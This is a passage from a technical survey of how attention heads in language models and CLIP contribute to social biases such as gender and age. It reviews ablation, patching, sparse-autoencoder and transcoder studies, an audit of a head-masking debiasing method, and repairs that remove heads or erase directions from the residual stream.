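No published study appears to estimate dividends or interaction indices for the effect of attention heads on a social bias. Alam reviews the statistics that researchers have used to select bias heads, none of which is an interaction index. They include ablation of one head at a time, gradients and direct contributions to the first token of an answer.

In the closest work, Dasu and colleagues searched for sets of heads to remove from six language models. For each model, they measured bias and perplexity with 27,000 to 57,000 random masks. They trained two small neural networks to predict these results from the mask, and used the predictions to search for a set that lowered bias without raising perplexity much. For Llama-2-7B, a prediction took about a third of a millisecond, compared with 13 minutes for a real measurement.

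They compared the result with the method from *Fairness-Aware Structured Pruning in Transformers* (2023), which scores each head separately. Searching over sets gave both lower gender bias and lower perplexity in four of the six models. We would expect this if heads interact, but it isn't direct evidence that they do, because the two methods also search differently. The predictions were also imprecise. For Llama-2-7B, the typical error in predicted bias was about 0.07, which is larger than the final difference in bias between the two methods, about 0.03.

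The small networks can predict the effect of removing a set of heads, but Dasu and colleagues didn't use them to find out which heads interact. Their measurements could help answer that without further runs of the language model. They measured the bias for each of 27,493 masks on Llama-2-7B, and ProxySPEX fits its trees to this kind of data. If the masks removed 10% of heads on average, about 275 of them would remove any given pair. That might be enough to detect a strong interaction, but noise could easily hide a weak one, since each measurement used only a fraction of the bias prompts.

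## What studies of social bias in attention heads have found

To find out whether heads' effects on a bias add up, a researcher has to intervene on the heads separately and together and compare the results. Most studies of social bias don't make this comparison because they aim to rank heads or to remove a biased group of them. One of the earliest did, and found that the effects nearly added up.

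### The 2020 study of GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, which fits the stereotype, and "was screaming" suggests that she is the farmer. They measured how much the ratio of the probability of "was screaming" to that of "was caring" changed when they replaced "she" with "he". In GPT-2 small, the ratio rose by an average of about 12% over all 160 sentences, and by 25% over the 87 left after they dropped those with a negative or very small positive effect.

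To find the heads responsible for gender bias, researchers in one study kept "she" in the prompt but gave a head the attention weights it would have had after "he". Changing ten heads together had as much effect as changing all 144, and the first six selected were all in layers 4 and 5. Ten heads can match the total because the contributions of the other 134 roughly cancel, with many of them reducing the effect.

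Across five sizes of GPT-2, the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from their joint effect by only 0.7% to 11.3%. Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work largely independently and capture different aspects of the bias. Of the three heads with the largest effects, one attends to the person the stereotype suggests, another to the words just after that person, and the third to the other person.

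They also compared the effects of changing a head's weights in the same way in the "she" and "he" prompts. If the head didn't interact with the rest of the model, the two effects would be equal. A straight line fitted across heads and sentences had a slope of 1.04, so the effects were nearly equal on average. The line left about a fifth of the variation unexplained, so heads may still interact with the rest of the model in individual sentences.

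Much of this additivity probably arises because the two prompts differ by only one word. By the curvature bound in the section on ablation and patching, interactions shrink faster than separate effects when two prompts are nearly the same. The position of the changed word, the pronoun, also matters. Each position in GPT-2 can attend only to itself and to earlier positions, so every vector before the pronoun is identical in the two prompts. One head's change to a query can therefore interact with another head's change to a key only when the pronoun attends to itself. Changing a word early in the sentence would make many more interactions possible.

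For changes this small, the heads' separate effects on the ratio also nearly add up to their joint effect. If two heads each contribute half of the log-odds increase behind a 25% rise in the ratio, either one alone raises it by 11.8%, and the two effects sum to 23.6%.

When changes are large, their effects on the same kind of ratio are far from additive. In the experiment from the first section, which replaces "nurse" with "man", Vig and colleagues treated each coordinate of the vector at the profession word, in every layer, as a neuron. In GPT-2 small, changing all the neurons together raised the ratio of "he" to "she" by 112.3 times its original value, but the effects of changing them separately summed to only 4.0 times. In the largest model, the figures were 225.2 and 2.9. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons compound one another's effects.

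But measuring the effect as a ratio could produce such a gap even if the neurons didn't interact. Suppose 1,000 neurons each add 0.00473 to the log-odds of "he". Each would raise the ratio by about 0.47% on its own, so the separate increases sum to about 4.7 times the original ratio. Together, the neurons add 4.73 to the log-odds, which multiplies the ratio by 113, an increase of 112 times its original value. The comparison is rough because the published figures are averages over many prompts and neighbouring layers carry much of the same signal. Repeating the sum with log-odds would show how much of the gap comes from interactions between neurons.

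### Studies that search for biased heads

In *Bias A-head?*, Yang and colleagues measured gender bias with the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which compares how close stereotyped words, such as "emotional", are to female and male words in the model's final vectors. They scored each head by a derivative with respect to its mask $m_h$, which equals one in the normal model:

$$b_h = \frac{\partial\, |\text{SEAT}|}{\partial m_h}.$$

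A positive score predicts that slightly weakening the head will reduce the bias. In BERT, 45 of the 144 heads had positive scores. Yang and colleagues then removed several sets of heads. The last column measures prediction error, so lower is better.

| Heads removed from BERT | SEAT | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 4.09 |
| Three highest scores | 1.21 | 4.16 |
| All 45 positive scores | 1.21 | 5.75 |
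| Three lowest scores | 1.39 | 4.20 |
| Three random heads | 1.36 | 4.13 |
| 45 random heads | 1.46 | 5.80 |

Removing the other 42 positive heads did not lower the bias further, as it should have if the scores predicted the effect of removal and those effects added up. Interactions between heads could explain this, but so could the scoring method, since a derivative describes the effect of a small change to a head, not of removing it. SEAT also divides by a standard deviation, so even additive changes in closeness can have non-additive effects on the SEAT score. And removing 45 heads damaged the model, which may have changed the score for reasons unrelated to bias.

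Yang and colleagues selected heads using the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). Testing those heads with the same metric is circular, so they repeated the test with a metric based on word probabilities. The association of women with the arts rather than science fell from 0.97 to 0.33 when they removed 40 heads, then rose to 0.62 when they removed all 45. The heads don't have to interact to produce this reversal, because a head that raises SEAT scores may lower another measure of bias.

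They also swapped "women" and "men" in 500 stereotyped sentences from Reddit. In heads with positive scores, attention from the stereotyped word to the gender word was higher on average in the original sentences than in the swapped ones. Other heads showed no significant difference. This is evidence that the positive-scoring heads respond to gendered stereotypes, but it doesn't show how much the model's output depends on those heads.

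Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Adapting Transformer-Components Responsible for Gender Bias*, compared three methods for finding the heads in GPT-2 small that affect the choice between "he" and "she" after sentences such as "The nurse said that". The first method patched each head separately and selected the ten with the largest effects, the second removed unimportant connections one by one, and the third used gradients to learn a mask over all the heads at once. Five heads appeared in all three sets of results.

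The selected heads were mostly in the final layers, whereas the 2020 study found the largest effects in the middle layers. Chintam and colleagues suggest that the choice of dataset explains the difference. In their test sentences, information about the profession has to reach the last position before the model can predict a pronoun. In the 2020 sentences, the pronoun is already there and the model has to determine whom it refers to. Where "gender bias" appears in one network may therefore depend on which gender-related behaviour a researcher measures.

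Chintam and colleagues point out that choosing the ten heads with the largest individual effects assumes the heads act independently. The learned mask avoids this assumption, and four of the ten heads it selected were on neither of the other lists. But its training also penalizes changes to the rest of the model's predictions, so the difference in selection isn't clear evidence that the heads interact.

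They tested the selected heads by retraining only those heads on sentences with equal numbers of male and female pronouns. Scores on CrowS-Pairs, a test of whether models prefer stereotyped sentences, improved by 3.5% to 4.8%, while retraining ten random heads gave no improvement. On WinoBias, which tests pronouns and occupations, retraining the selected heads improved the score by 0.9% to 1.4% and retraining random heads improved it by 1.9%, but none of these changes was significant. The evidence that the selected heads matter for gender bias in general is therefore mixed. Retraining can also give a head new behavior, so an improved score doesn't show that the head caused the original bias.

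In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) made a bias easier to trace by adding it to the model themselves. They introduced a new token for a country and trained only that token's vectors on 500 paragraphs containing a stereotype, such as that people from the country are always late. They then scored each head by its direct contribution to the first token of a biased answer, minus its contribution to the first token of an unbiased one, and set the highest-scoring heads to zero.

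Islam and colleagues tested the result on real countries to guard against finding heads that respond only to the invented token. Another language model rated how stereotyped the answers were. When human raters saw a difference between two answers, they agreed with that model about which was more stereotyped 88% of the time. Islam and colleagues report that the method reduces stereotypes and largely preserves other abilities. But like UniBias, it selects heads by their direct effects and then relies on the total effect of removing them. A successful removal shows that the set of heads matters, but not whether their effects are additive.

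D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, found a wide gap between what a probe could detect and what an ablation changed. The probe was a small neural network that received the outputs of all the heads for two sentences and had to identify the stereotyped one. It was correct 73% of the time for GPT-2 small and 80% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. D'Souza then used Shapley values to find the heads that contributed most to the probe and the most important coordinates within them. Removing about 5% of the coordinates from the probe's input reduced its accuracy to chance.

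Removing the most important coordinates from the language models had almost no effect on their preferences. The proportion of cases in which GPT-2 favoured the stereotyped sentence fell from 55.97% to 55.85%, and for Llama it fell from 58.22% to 57.68%. (No preference would be 50%.)

D'Souza's explanation is redundancy: the stereotype could be present in many other components and bypass the removed ones through the residual stream. A probe on the token embeddings alone was already 73% accurate, so the information is available before any head has run. Alternatively, the model may make little use of the information the probe found. The fall to chance shows only what that probe relied on, since a new probe trained on the remaining coordinates might still succeed. Removing many more suspected copies together would help distinguish between the two explanations.

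### Gender and age in CLIP

The most detailed figures for separate and joint ablations come from the study of CLIP by Yasser and colleagues. They tested a version with 384 heads on 25,416 photographs of people in 42 professions. The model's labels differed significantly between men and women in 19 professions, and between age groups in seven. It labelled 78.2% of female doctors as nurses, compared with 39.4% of male doctors.

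To find candidate heads, they compared each head's average output for a profession with text descriptions of that profession and of demographic groups. They selected a head if its output matched one group clearly better than the others and was related to the profession. This required two thresholds, so they tried 2,400 combinations and kept the one that gave the lowest bias without reducing accuracy.

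For gender, this procedure selected four heads in the last three layers. Ablating all four reduced the average Cramér's $V$ from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Yasser and colleagues compared this with ablating ten *layer-matched random controls*, which are random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Matching by layer matters because heads near the output usually have larger direct effects. Ablating these controls left the average $V$ at 0.381, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

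Choosing the thresholds on the test photographs favours the selected heads, but it is unlikely to explain this result. If the results for random sets were normally distributed, the best of 2,400 would typically be about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean, but the selected set was more than nine away. The heads therefore affect gender bias, but the reduction is only 5% of the average $V$, so most of the measured bias remains.

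The effect was much larger for doctors. Ablating one head in the final layer raised the proportion of female doctors whom CLIP labelled correctly from 13.4% to 26.3%. Ablating all four raised it to 29.6%, compared with 38.3% for men. The single head accounted for most of the reduction among craftspeople. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 points, so Yasser and colleagues treat ablation as a way to diagnose the bias rather than repair it.

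As an earlier section showed, the separate changes in $V$ for doctors don't sum to the joint change. The same is true of the other two professions that Yasser and colleagues examined in detail.

| Profession and attribute | Original $V$ | Sum of separate changes | Joint change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, gender | 0.399 | −0.246 | −0.187 |
| Craftspeople, gender | 0.279 | −0.071 | −0.059 |
| Guards, age | 0.238 | +0.019 | +0.009 |

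The method changes only direct contributions to the final image vector, which add up exactly. These gaps therefore come from the choice of label and the formula for $V$, and are not evidence that heads interact inside CLIP.

For female craftspeople, ablating the heads separately changed the number of correct labels by +12, +1, −1 and −2, a total of 10, while ablating them together increased it by 15 (counts converted from percentages). The totals differ because a label changes only when one profession's score overtakes another's, which may take several small changes for some photographs. The method excludes interactions in later layers by design, so it can't show that the heads' effects would add up in the running model.

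For age, the procedure selected three heads, but ablating them reduced the average $V$ only from 0.224 to 0.222. CLIP recognized 89.3% of young guards and 44.8% of older ones, and the ablation left the rate for older guards unchanged. The final-layer head that mattered most for gender was also one of the three age heads, and ablating it alone made the age bias among guards slightly worse. Yasser and colleagues suggest that CLIP encodes age more diffusely than gender, but note that their selection method may work less well for age.

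The weak result for age doesn't show an interaction between heads either. As in the earlier example of gender and clothing, a single late head can carry the result of an interaction to the output, and ablating that head would then remove the bias. The age bias may instead reach the output through many heads, through MLPs, or through heads that the text descriptions missed. There were also only 29 older guards, so one prediction changes the accuracy for that group by 3.4 points.

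The same decomposition could help distinguish these possibilities without ablation, because it gives each head's exact contribution to the difference in scores between younger and older people. Ranking all 384 contributions would show whether a few heads account for most of the difference or many heads each contribute a little.

### An audit of a method for finding biased heads

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*, present a method called DiffHeads, which was later audited in detail. They asked eight models questions such as "Who do you think is more trustworthy? Men or women." The models' average unfairness score was 51.8 when they had to answer directly and 9.4 when they were prompted to think step by step.

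DiffHeads scores a head by how strongly its contribution to the residual stream points in the direction of the response. It computes the scores separately for fair and unfair responses, and removes the heads that rank highly only for the unfair ones. Han and colleagues report that this reduced unfairness by 49.4% for direct answers and 40.3% for step-by-step answers. They criticize an earlier method for measuring heads one at a time and overlooking groups. But DiffHeads also scores each head by its own output, so it can't detect a group whose heads matter only in combination.

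One study's initial evidence for biased heads came from the last layer of a Qwen model. When the model answered directly, removing the heads associated with unfair answers changed the unfairness score by up to 18 points, compared with at most 2 for heads associated with fair answers. When it reasoned step by step, the changes were up to 60 and 7 points, respectively. These are absolute changes, so they show that the heads affect the score but not whether removing them makes the answers fairer.

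Alam's audit, *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, applied the method to Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. An answer counted as unfair if it chose one of the two groups and as fair if it declined or hedged. The difference between the two kinds of prompt reappeared. Qwen gave unfair answers 80% of the time when it answered directly and 22.5% when it reasoned step by step.

Alam then tested whether the heads' scores reflected the length of the answers. Choosing a group usually takes fewer words than declining to choose, so unfair answers tend to be short. Alam ranked the heads by how the same scores differed between long and short answers, ignoring fairness. In Qwen, the correlation between this ranking and the fairness ranking was −0.950, and nine of the ten heads most associated with unfairness were among the ten most associated with short answers. Several further checks also suggested that the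 scores reflected length.

An experiment showed that the heads were not tracking answer length. Alam kept the questions and the ten selected heads fixed, but added two prompts, one asking for a long explanation and the other for a single short sentence. This produced more long unfair answers and short fair ones, which the original data mostly lacked. Across all four prompts, the heads' score still had a correlation of −0.758 with length. Within each prompt, however, the correlation was −0.68 for direct answers, −0.28 for long explanations, −0.03 for short sentences and +0.22 for step-by-step answers. If the heads tracked length, the correlation shouldn't disappear or change sign.

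The choice of prompt alone explained 64% of the variation in the score, while length and fairness together explained 52%. Scores were high for the short-sentence and step-by-step prompts and low for the prompt that asked for long explanations, although the answers to that prompt were intermediate in length. The four prompts also differed in wording and format, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

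For the same prompt, unfair answers scored higher than fair ones. But among the short answers, whether an answer was unfair matched whether it named a social group in 59 of 60 cases. This is partly by definition, because an answer has to choose a group to count as unfair. These data therefore can't show whether the heads respond to a stereotype or just to a word such as "men".

Alam then tested the effect of removing the selected heads. The method's description left some choices open, so Alam tried two versions of the score on each model. The rate of unfair answers rose by 0.013 to 0.111 in three of the four cases. It fell in the fourth, the Llama result mentioned earlier, but Alam excluded that result because so much of the text was broken.

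Damage from removing heads can look like a reduction in bias. In an earlier test on Qwen, removing one random set of heads appeared to turn 19 unfair answers into fair ones, but 14 of the 19 new answers contained faults such as repeated words. A rule based on whether an answer clearly chooses between groups may classify these answers as neutral. If researchers instead count every unclassifiable answer as "not unfair", a more damaged model gets a better score.

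Alam also removed from each model ten random sets of heads, matched by layer to the selected heads. Qwen's rate of unfair answers was 0.762 before removal and ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 across the random sets that left the text readable. The questions were the same each time and the model's choice of words was deterministic, so the differences came from which heads Alam removed. A researcher who tested only one random set could have concluded that random removal reduces bias, increases it or leaves it unchanged.

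To check that the experiment could detect an effect, Alam ran a positive control, removing the heads that ranked highly for fair answers but not for unfair ones. Eight fair answers from Qwen and 13 from Llama became unfair, and none changed in the opposite direction. This shows that the setup can detect the effect of removing ten heads. It is weaker evidence that the score finds special heads, because removing three of the random sets made between 12 and 19 of Qwen's fair answers unfair.

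The audit recommends several checks for studies of this kind:

1. Use the same scores to rank heads by a rival property, such as length, and compare the result with the ranking for bias.
2. If the rival property fits, break its link with bias in an experiment, because correlations can support the wrong explanation.
3. Compare the selected heads with at least ten random sets matched by layer, and report the full range of results.
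4. Count broken answers on the bias test itself, and state how they enter the calculation.
5. Where possible, include a positive control that should produce an effect.

These checks help establish that a score measures bias and that removing the heads reduces it. Testing whether the heads' effects are additive would also require removing the heads separately, which the audit didn't do.

Han and colleagues could reply that the audit wasn't an exact replication. Alam used 60 questions to select heads, compared with 2,516 in the original study, and compressed both models to 4-bit precision. Han and colleagues don't say how many heads to select or fully define the reference direction, so a third version of the score might pick better heads. Alam also replaced the original language-model judge with a rule applied only to the first 250 characters of each answer, and the same person did all the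 human labelling used to check it. Testing the exact heads from the original study on both sets of questions would resolve much of this disagreement.

Other heads may also duplicate the biased ones, in which case removing ten heads would leave the bias in place even if all ten carried it. The audit doesn't rule this out, and Alam doesn't claim that heads contain no bias. But the method would still fail at its purpose, which is to reduce bias by removing the selected heads.

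Alam extends part of the criticism to studies that compare sentences differing in one word, such as "women" and "men", where the bias label coincides almost perfectly with the presence of the gendered word. This seems less serious, because the researcher chooses the word and keeps the rest of the sentence fixed. If the output changes, either gender or the wording caused it, and comparing with paraphrases can help separate the two. In the audited method, however, the model writes the answers, so fairness, length and wording can all vary together.

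### Sorting the evidence

Most of these studies didn't make the measurements needed to tell spread, duplicated and interacting biases apart, so the labels below are the best available but still tentative.

| Study and bias | Best description | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues, gender, heads | Spread over about ten heads | Separate effects nearly sum to the joint effect, but only for one-word changes |
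| Vig and colleagues, gender, neurons | Undetermined | The probability ratio could produce the compounding |
| Yang and colleagues, gender in BERT | Undetermined | Removing 45 heads does no more than removing three, but the scores or the metric may explain this |
| Chintam and colleagues, gender | Undetermined | No comparison of separate and joint effects |
| Islam and colleagues, nationality | Undetermined | Selection by direct effects, followed by removal as a group |
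| D'Souza, several stereotypes | Possibly duplicated | A probe can read the stereotype, but removal changes little; the model may not use what the probe reads |
| Yasser and colleagues, gender | Spread unevenly, with one important head | Direct contributions add by design, and most of the average bias remains |
| Yasser and colleagues, age | Undetermined | The search may have missed the relevant components |
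| Han and colleagues, choices between groups | Possibly mismeasured | The scores depend heavily on the prompt, and the audit found no valid reduction |

The important head in CLIP doesn't qualify as the location of the gender bias. Its output is related to gender, but ablating it leaves a $V$ of 0.237 for doctors, and Yasser and colleagues didn't test whether inserting its output from a photograph of a woman would produce the bias. *Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* (2026) also tests removing high-scoring heads, in BERT, GPT-2 and smaller versions of both.

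None of these studies establishes that a social bias comes from an interaction between heads, but their methods were unlikely to detect one. The near-additive result from 2020 comes from prompts that differ in one word, the CLIP study excludes effects that pass through later layers, and most of the others don't compare removing heads separately with removing them together. A better test would use prompts that vary two attributes, such as gender and age, and measure the gap between answer logits after removing each head alone and after removing both.

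## Replacing the head as the unit of analysis and repair

In the two-head model, the bias is in one direction that combines the two heads' outputs, not in either head alone. In a trained model, researchers have to learn such directions from data and then check that the model uses them, because a learned direction can combine signals that the model processes separately.

### Features that run across a layer's heads

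A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one on each layer's concatenated head outputs, before the output matrix. If $z$ is the concatenated vector, the autoencoder computes

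$$f_i = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot z + c_i), \qquad \hat z = \sum_i f_i\, d_i + b,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, with length one, and $f_i$ is its activation. The standard training objective is to minimize

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction errors, and the second pushes most activations to zero.

Since $z$ is a concatenation, each $d_i$ splits into one slice $d_{i,h}$ per head. Kissane and colleagues measure a head's share of a feature by the length of its slice:

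$$\text{share of head } h = \frac{\lVert d_{i,h} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}.$$

The feature's input is also an exact sum of one term per head, $w_{i,h} \cdot z_h$, so we can see which heads activated it on a given text.

In the two-head model, the concatenated vector is $(a, b)$. An autoencoder could use separate features for "man", "woman", "older" and "younger". Two of them would be active for every applicant, each at 1, for a total of 2. It could instead use one feature for each kind of applicant, such as $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ for older men. Only one feature would be active, at $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the outputs perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the second, in which every feature is split equally between the two heads.

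With this dictionary, the interaction becomes a sum. Removing the feature for older men sets both head outputs to zero, which lowers those applicants' score from +1 to −1 and halves the gap. Removing the feature for younger women removes the other half.

However, the autoencoder is trained only on the heads' outputs, so it would learn the same four features even if the classifier used only $a$ and not age. A feature for older men therefore shows that the heads carry both signals, but only an intervention can show that the model combines them.

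The reconstruction is also incomplete. Kissane and colleagues inserted it into GPT-2 small one layer at a time and recovered between 76% and 99% of the performance lost by zeroing that layer's output. A bias as small as the half-unit shift in the biography experiment could lie entirely in the reconstruction error, so a researcher should ablate or patch the error separately. Attention outputs may be especially hard to reconstruct. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) found that they have a low-rank structure and describes this as a challenge for sparse dictionaries.

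### Heads with several jobs and jobs with several heads

Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features most associated with each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of heads do at least two tasks. For example, one head in layer 10 both copies digits and completes web addresses. Ablating it hurt performance on each task more than ablating any other head in the layer did.

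*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a tool for inspecting heads, describes an especially clear case of one head doing several jobs. An early head in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku links the two tokens of a year such as 1776, links the pieces of long words, and links each line break to an earlier one. According to the paper, later layers can still distinguish these jobs because a head's output has many dimensions and each job can use different ones. A single neuron writes along only one direction, so later layers need other neurons to distinguish its jobs. Setting a head's output to zero therefore removes all its jobs, while removing a few dimensions might remove only one.

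One job can also be spread over several heads. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced each attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 narrow heads, of which 64 are active at a time. They counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each narrow head's output. About half needed one, a quarter needed two, and the rest needed three or more. The paper's main text gives a lower figure for the share spread over several heads, about 25%. One narrow head that predicts a repeated "you" came almost equally from two original heads, both of which continue repeated text.

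Luger and colleagues have a stricter standard. They look for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several are viewed together, and they report "no confirmed example in a real LLM". The two findings are compatible because two heads that add to the same feature may each be easy to understand. Their contributions add up whether the later layers need one or both.

Heads that look like copies on some inputs may differ on others. GPT-2 small has two heads in layer 5 that continue repeated sequences. Kissane and colleagues found that one does so mainly when at least two preceding tokens match, while the other needs only one matching token. A researcher who tested only long repetitions could mistake the two heads for duplicates.

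In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that later heads can also take over the function of altered heads during an experiment. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing "Aunt" with the name "Sally" from earlier in the text, they had to change what roughly 3% to 10% of its heads attended to. When they held the other heads' attention patterns fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

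Some of this spread isn't necessary for good performance. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, retrained GPT-2 with a penalty on the number of connections between tokens, while keeping its prediction loss close to the original. Only 0.22% of the connections remained active. On a task of copying a string of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer, down from 61 before the retraining.

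Retraining could make a bias easier to find in the same way, but it produces a different model, so the nine heads don't show which parts of the original model produced the behavior. A developer would also have to check that the bias survived the retraining. Draye and colleagues ranked heads by their individual effects, so part of the reduction may come from duplicate heads, which this ranking handles badly.

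### Tracing the nonlinear step

A *transcoder* replaces an MLP with a wider layer in which only a few features are active at a time. It has the same form as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace connections through MLPs, splitting each connection into a part fixed by the weights and a part that depends on the input. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) introduced the cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers.

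*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how researchers use transcoders to build a model that behaves exactly like the original on one prompt. They add an error term equal to the transcoder's error and hold the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. Every remaining connection between active features is then linear, so each head's contribution to a feature is again a dot product.

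For an older man in the two-head model, a perfect transcoder has one active feature, with an input of $a + b = 2$. Each head contributes 1, and subtracting the constant gives the score of +1. This description is exact, but an additive model would produce the same one. Using it to predict the score when both heads' outputs change to those of a younger woman gives 1 − 4 = −3. The true score is +1, because the second neuron is now active instead of the first.

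For an older woman, no feature is active, so the trace contains only the constant. She scores low because the two heads' contributions cancel, but we can see this only by comparing her trace with those of other applicants. Researchers who use transcoders to find an interaction therefore need prompts that vary both attributes, as they do with patching.

A transcoder can also reproduce an MLP's output by a different mechanism. Olah (2025) tested this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* with the absolute-value function, $|x| = \text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(-x)$, which is also what the MLP in the two-head model computes before subtracting one. Transcoders normally learned the two correct features for each coordinate. But when one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned an extra feature just for that input, although the original function treats it like any other.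 Penalizing differences between the transcoder's derivatives and the original network's largely fixed this.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, reports that these transcoders replaced multi-step computations with sums of one-step computations in a small logical model whose true workings were known. This problem matters even more for interactions, because a bias that a model builds up over several layers could look like a set of separate contributions.

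It may be better to start with the MLP's own neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found many features that closely matched a single neuron. In late layers, these features accounted for about half of all feature activations. The other features varied more between training runs and didn't match the MLP's derivatives. Keeping only the most active neurons and adding a trained linear correction preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately.

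Neurons are a poorer guide in early layers and for very specific combinations. For about 76% of 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature was most active on the phrase itself, while almost none of the best neurons were. That could matter for a bias triggered by a full name.

Holding attention patterns fixed also leaves out interactions between queries and keys. Kamath and colleagues recover some of these by writing the query-side and key-side vectors as sums of features. Apart from constants and errors, the attention score is then

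$$s = \sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\, \big(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, u_j\big),$$

where $f_i$ and $g_j$ are activations of features with directions $v_i$ and $u_j$, and $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is a product, so it vanishes if either feature is absent.

Claude 3.5 Haiku used two sets of heads when asked whether a banana is yellow. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other when it doesn't. Changing the colour features on the query side was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No". Heads that respond to a mismatch between "she" and "engineer" could produce a stereotype in the same way, but Kamath and colleagues didn't look for such heads. Their method explains the attention score at one position but not how positions compete in the softmax, and on some prompts the error terms obscured where the important features came from.

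### Removing heads or parts of heads

A repair can use different units from the analysis. Engineers can set whole heads to zero, remove a few directions from the outputs of selected heads, or erase a direction from the residual stream.

| Repair | Bias spread thinly | Duplicated bias | Bias from an interaction | What it may damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting heads to zero | Removes the selected heads' share | Works only if every copy goes | One necessary head can be enough | Every other job of those heads |
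| Removing directions from selected heads | Removes the selected heads' share | Works only if every copy goes | Works if the directions carry a necessary signal | Legitimate uses of the attribute in those heads |
| Erasing a direction from the residual stream | Can remove all of it at once | Can remove every copy written so far | Works on a necessary signal before the MLP, or on the result after it | Every later use of the attribute |

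*Toward Localizing and Repairing Bias in Transformer Attention Heads* compares the first two repairs. Its method, ROBIN, ranks heads by how strongly the model's loss on gendered pronouns responds to small changes in their attention weights. For each selected head, it takes up to 400 pairs of WinoBias sentences that differ only in their pronouns and records how the head's output changes. It keeps the four directions that account for most of this change, as the rows of a matrix $V$, and subtracts them from the output:

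$$z_h' = z_h - V^\top V z_h.$$

A GPT-2 head has 64 dimensions, so 60 remain. The bias measure is the average absolute difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities the model gives to the original and the swapped pronouns. The table shows results for 20 heads. The zeroed heads come from a simpler version of the ranking. The perplexities are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Gap before | Gap, heads zeroed | Gap, ROBIN | Perplexity before | Perplexity, heads zeroed | Perplexity, ROBIN |
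|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 45.97 | 20.73 | 19.14 | 12.11 | 13.43 | 11.98 |
| DistilBERT | 10.78 | 2.15 | 2.51 | 13.56 | 25.16 | 14.48 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34 | 10.50 | 9.78 | 71.35 | 96.31 | 75.59 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65 | 4.49 | 6.95 | 126.23 | 311.88 | 135.29 |

ROBIN reduced the gap about as much as zeroing heads did in three models and less in DistilGPT-2, and it damaged general text prediction far less. The rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so most of the difference probably comes from how the methods changed the heads. This fits the evidence that heads perform several functions in different dimensions.

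It is less clear how much bias either method removed. The study used WinoBias to rank the heads, find the directions and measure the result. Scores on a second benchmark, StereoSet, did not change consistently. The study also had no control with random heads. In addition, the gap between the pronouns' probabilities can shrink because a model becomes less confident about every pronoun. If the two probabilities fall from 60% and 30% to 20% and 10%, the gap drops from 30 to 10 percentage points, but the model still prefers one pronoun by two to one.

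ROBIN's ranking has an advantage for interactions because it averages the sizes of the responses, so effects with opposite signs on different prompts can't cancel. In the two-head model, it could select the first head, and removing the gender direction there would remove the bias. But the ranking doesn't compare the two sentences in a pair, so a head that matters for predicting any word at that position could also rank highly.

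### Erasing a direction from the residual stream

The residual stream contains the sum of all the heads' outputs, so editing it doesn't require identifying which heads carry the bias. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested such an edit on hiring decisions. They first found that instructions not to discriminate, which worked in simple tests, failed once the prompt included details such as a company's name and culture or a rule to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then favoured black and female candidates by up to 12%.

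At each layer, they computed the average activation for each of two groups, such as men and women, and took the difference as the direction to erase, after rescaling each coordinate by its standard deviation. If $u$ is this direction with length one, and $m$ is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along it, the edit is

$$x' = x - (u \cdot x - m)\,u.$$

Every activation then has the same value along $u$. Using the midpoint matters because setting the value to zero left some models, including Gemma-3, unable to give valid answers.

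Karvonen and Marks found the directions with synthetic prompts and tested them on real résumés. The edit reduced the differences to below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%. It also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college's alumni group. MMLU scores fell by less than 0.5% for Gemma-2 and Mistral-24B and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models.

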